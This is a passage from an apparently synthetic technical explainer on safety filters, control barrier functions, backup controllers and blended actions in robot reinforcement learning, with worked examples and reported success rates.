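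Markgraf and colleagues compared two places to put the filter. It can be part of the environment, where the critic learns the value of proposed actions from their filtered results, or it can be the last layer of the policy, where the program calculates how the filtered action depends on the proposed one. They proved that the best achievable value is the same either way, but training can differ. With the filter inside a deterministic policy, the slope of the value with respect to the proposed action is exactly zero in the direction that the filter removes. With the filter in the environment, the critic should learn the same flat region, but its approximation errors usually leave some slope for the policy to follow.

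One study compared placing the safety filter in the environment with placing it in the policy. It tested TD3 and A2C, an actor-critic method with random actions, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the heating of a building, with seven training runs per setting. For A2C, the two placements are mathematically equivalent and gave the same results. For TD3, placing the filter in the environment was clearly better on three of the four tasks, because several runs with the filter in the policy did not converge.

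A penalty on the distance between proposed and filtered actions largely solved this problem. In the wall example, the squared distance is 0.0001 for a proposed step of 0.03 and 0.23 for a step of 0.5, so training again favors the smaller step. With suitable penalties, the filter in the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. On the pendulum, large penalty weights made the version with the filter in the environment much worse. On the navigation task, where the best path runs close to obstacles, every form of penalty slightly reduced A2C's return.

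### Training with a filter and running without it

A filter may be too slow for a robot's computer, or need more accurate measurements than its sensors provide. Yang and colleagues therefore use the barrier function during training and remove the filter afterwards. In their method, CBF-RL, the filter corrects each proposed velocity v in the simulator. A simplified model treats the robot as a point whose velocity the policy chooses directly, and the condition becomes

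∇h·v ≥ −α·h

In this continuous-time form, α is a rate per second. With only one such condition, a short formula gives the nearest safe velocity without any optimisation. Suppose the robot is 0.1 metres from a wall, α is 2 per second, and the policy proposes moving at 0.3 metres per second towards the wall and 0.4 along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 metres per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

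If the proposed velocity breaks the condition, the reward also includes a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. The table shows the share of 1,000 simulated navigation tests in which the robot succeeded.

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
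| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter alone came to rely on it. Without the filter, it did worse than the policy with no safety training, presumably because training had never exposed it to the results of its own unsafe actions. Adding the penalty to training corrected most of this problem.

The penalty seems to account for most of the benefit. With the filter off, the success rates of 92.7% and 91.9% are too close to distinguish in 1,000 tests. Training with the filter made a clearer difference when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion. The success rates were 91.7% with the filter and penalty and 87.6% with the penalty alone, a difference of about three standard errors. The filter also prevented violations during training, which matters if part of the training takes place on a real machine.

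Even with the filter on, about 1% of the tests failed. One possible reason is that the short formula accounts for only the nearest obstacle or wall, so a correction away from one obstacle may steer the robot towards another.

Yang and colleagues then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without seeing them, including steps 0.3 metres high on which a policy trained without CBF-RL caught its feet and stumbled. For stairs, the barrier was the distance between the moving foot and the next riser. The stair training also added a new target for foot height and a penalty on foot force. If the comparison policy was trained without these additions, they may explain part of the improvement.

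These demonstrations show that a policy can learn from a filter to avoid obstacles and then do so on a real humanoid. Their failure rate is unknown because no trial counts are given. Removing the filter also removes its guarantee, and in the navigation test it raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on what the robot might hit.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

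A filter's guarantee depends on a model, and α determines how much model error the filter can tolerate. Suppose the robot approaching the wall moves g times as far as commanded. The gap is multiplied by 1 − α·g at each step. With α = 0.2, the robot stays clear of the wall for any g below 5, but with α = 1, it hits the wall if g is even slightly above 1.

A smaller α gives less protection against a steady drift. If a slope in the floor moves the robot an extra 0.001 towards the wall at each step and the policy keeps pushing, the robot ends up 0.005 beyond the wall's position with α = 0.2, but only 0.001 beyond it with α = 1. Yang and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of the same form, in which the error from simulating in time steps can push h below zero by at most that error divided by the product of α and the step length. A designer who knows the largest possible drift can add it to the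 condition as a margin.

Krasowski and colleagues require a model that includes every safety-relevant behaviour of the real machine, with bounds on all disturbances. The model can be much simpler than the machine, as long as it includes too many behaviours rather than too few. Yang and colleagues' point model of the G1 leaves out balance, so a filter based on it could keep the robot from walking into a wall but not from falling over.

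The filter also depends on an accurate estimate of the plant's state. If a camera misses an obstacle, the barrier function has a high value at a dangerous state and the filter lets every action through. Any safety proof for the whole robot must therefore account for the accuracy of its sensors and perception software. Designers of cars and robots also often weaken the safety rule so that collisions caused by others do not count as violations.

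Suppose next that worn brakes halve the available force. The robot with velocity 0.05 then needs a distance of 0.275 instead of 0.15 to stop. A filter designed for the original brakes would intervene too late, even if its measurements and its map of the walls were perfect.

A backup controller must work from the robot's current state, even in the middle of a fast movement. A wheeled robot can usually brake to a stop, but a running robot with both feet off the ground can't, so its backup has to control the landing. A push may also carry the robot outside the certified region before any safeguard can act. Engineers can still use the backup there, but the proof no longer applies.

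A controller's stability proof may be wrong. Some actor-critic controllers add a "robustifying term", an extra part of the action meant to guarantee stability by compensating for the networks' errors. *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2021) identifies a fault in the stability argument for one general scheme of this kind and gives a counterexample. It concludes that the fault cannot be fixed without substantially rethinking the approach.

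### Caution and dependence on the filter

Filters and backups are often more conservative than the machine requires. If the backup for the scalar plant uses at most half of the maximum force of 1, it can recover only from deviations below 5. The monitor then has to interrupt the network there, although full force could recover from almost 10. As an extreme example, Krasowski and colleagues point out that a car is always safe if it stands at the side of the road forever.

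Using several backup controllers instead of one leaves the high-performance controller more room to operate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) combines the regions of attraction of several verified controllers while a vehicle is running and chooses between them according to the situation. In the paper's experiments, the vehicle stayed safe despite injected faults and while a behaviour-cloned controller was driving. Switching between controllers needs its own proof of stability, because alternating between two stable controllers can produce an unstable loop.

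The backup can also be learned. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* starts with several hand-designed backup policies and trains another to enlarge the set of states from which the plant can stay safe, while respecting the limits of the motors. The learned backup doesn't have to be reliable in every state, because the method counts a state as safe only if a predicted run under one of the backups stays safe and ends in a region already known to be safe.

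Sharing information between the controllers may also prevent unnecessary switches to the safe one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one for this purpose.

Abrupt interventions cause further trouble. Jäger and colleagues list chattering, or rapid switching, as a drawback of safety filters. Cao and colleagues add that sudden corrections make the critic's estimates less accurate and the policy gradient noisier. Their AutoSafe method blends the two actions instead:

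applied action = (1 − w)·(policy's action) + w·(backup's action)

The backup's weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. The policy's random exploration shrinks as w rises, falling to half its usual size at w = 0.5. Because the blend changes smoothly, the policy can still learn from steps in which the backup took part. Cao and colleagues tested the method in simulations and in training on a physical cart-pole.

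A blend of two good actions isn't always a good action. If the policy steers left around a post and the backup steers right, an equal blend steers straight into the post. So AutoSafe can keep a hard check on the final action for such cases, which brings back some of the abruptness.

A policy's dependence on a filter is dangerous only if the filter fails or is removed. The filter can fail along with the policy if they share a fault, for example a bad sensor that both rely on, or someone may switch it off to save computing time. Engineers can check for this dependence by running the policy in simulation with the filter off, as Yang and colleagues did.
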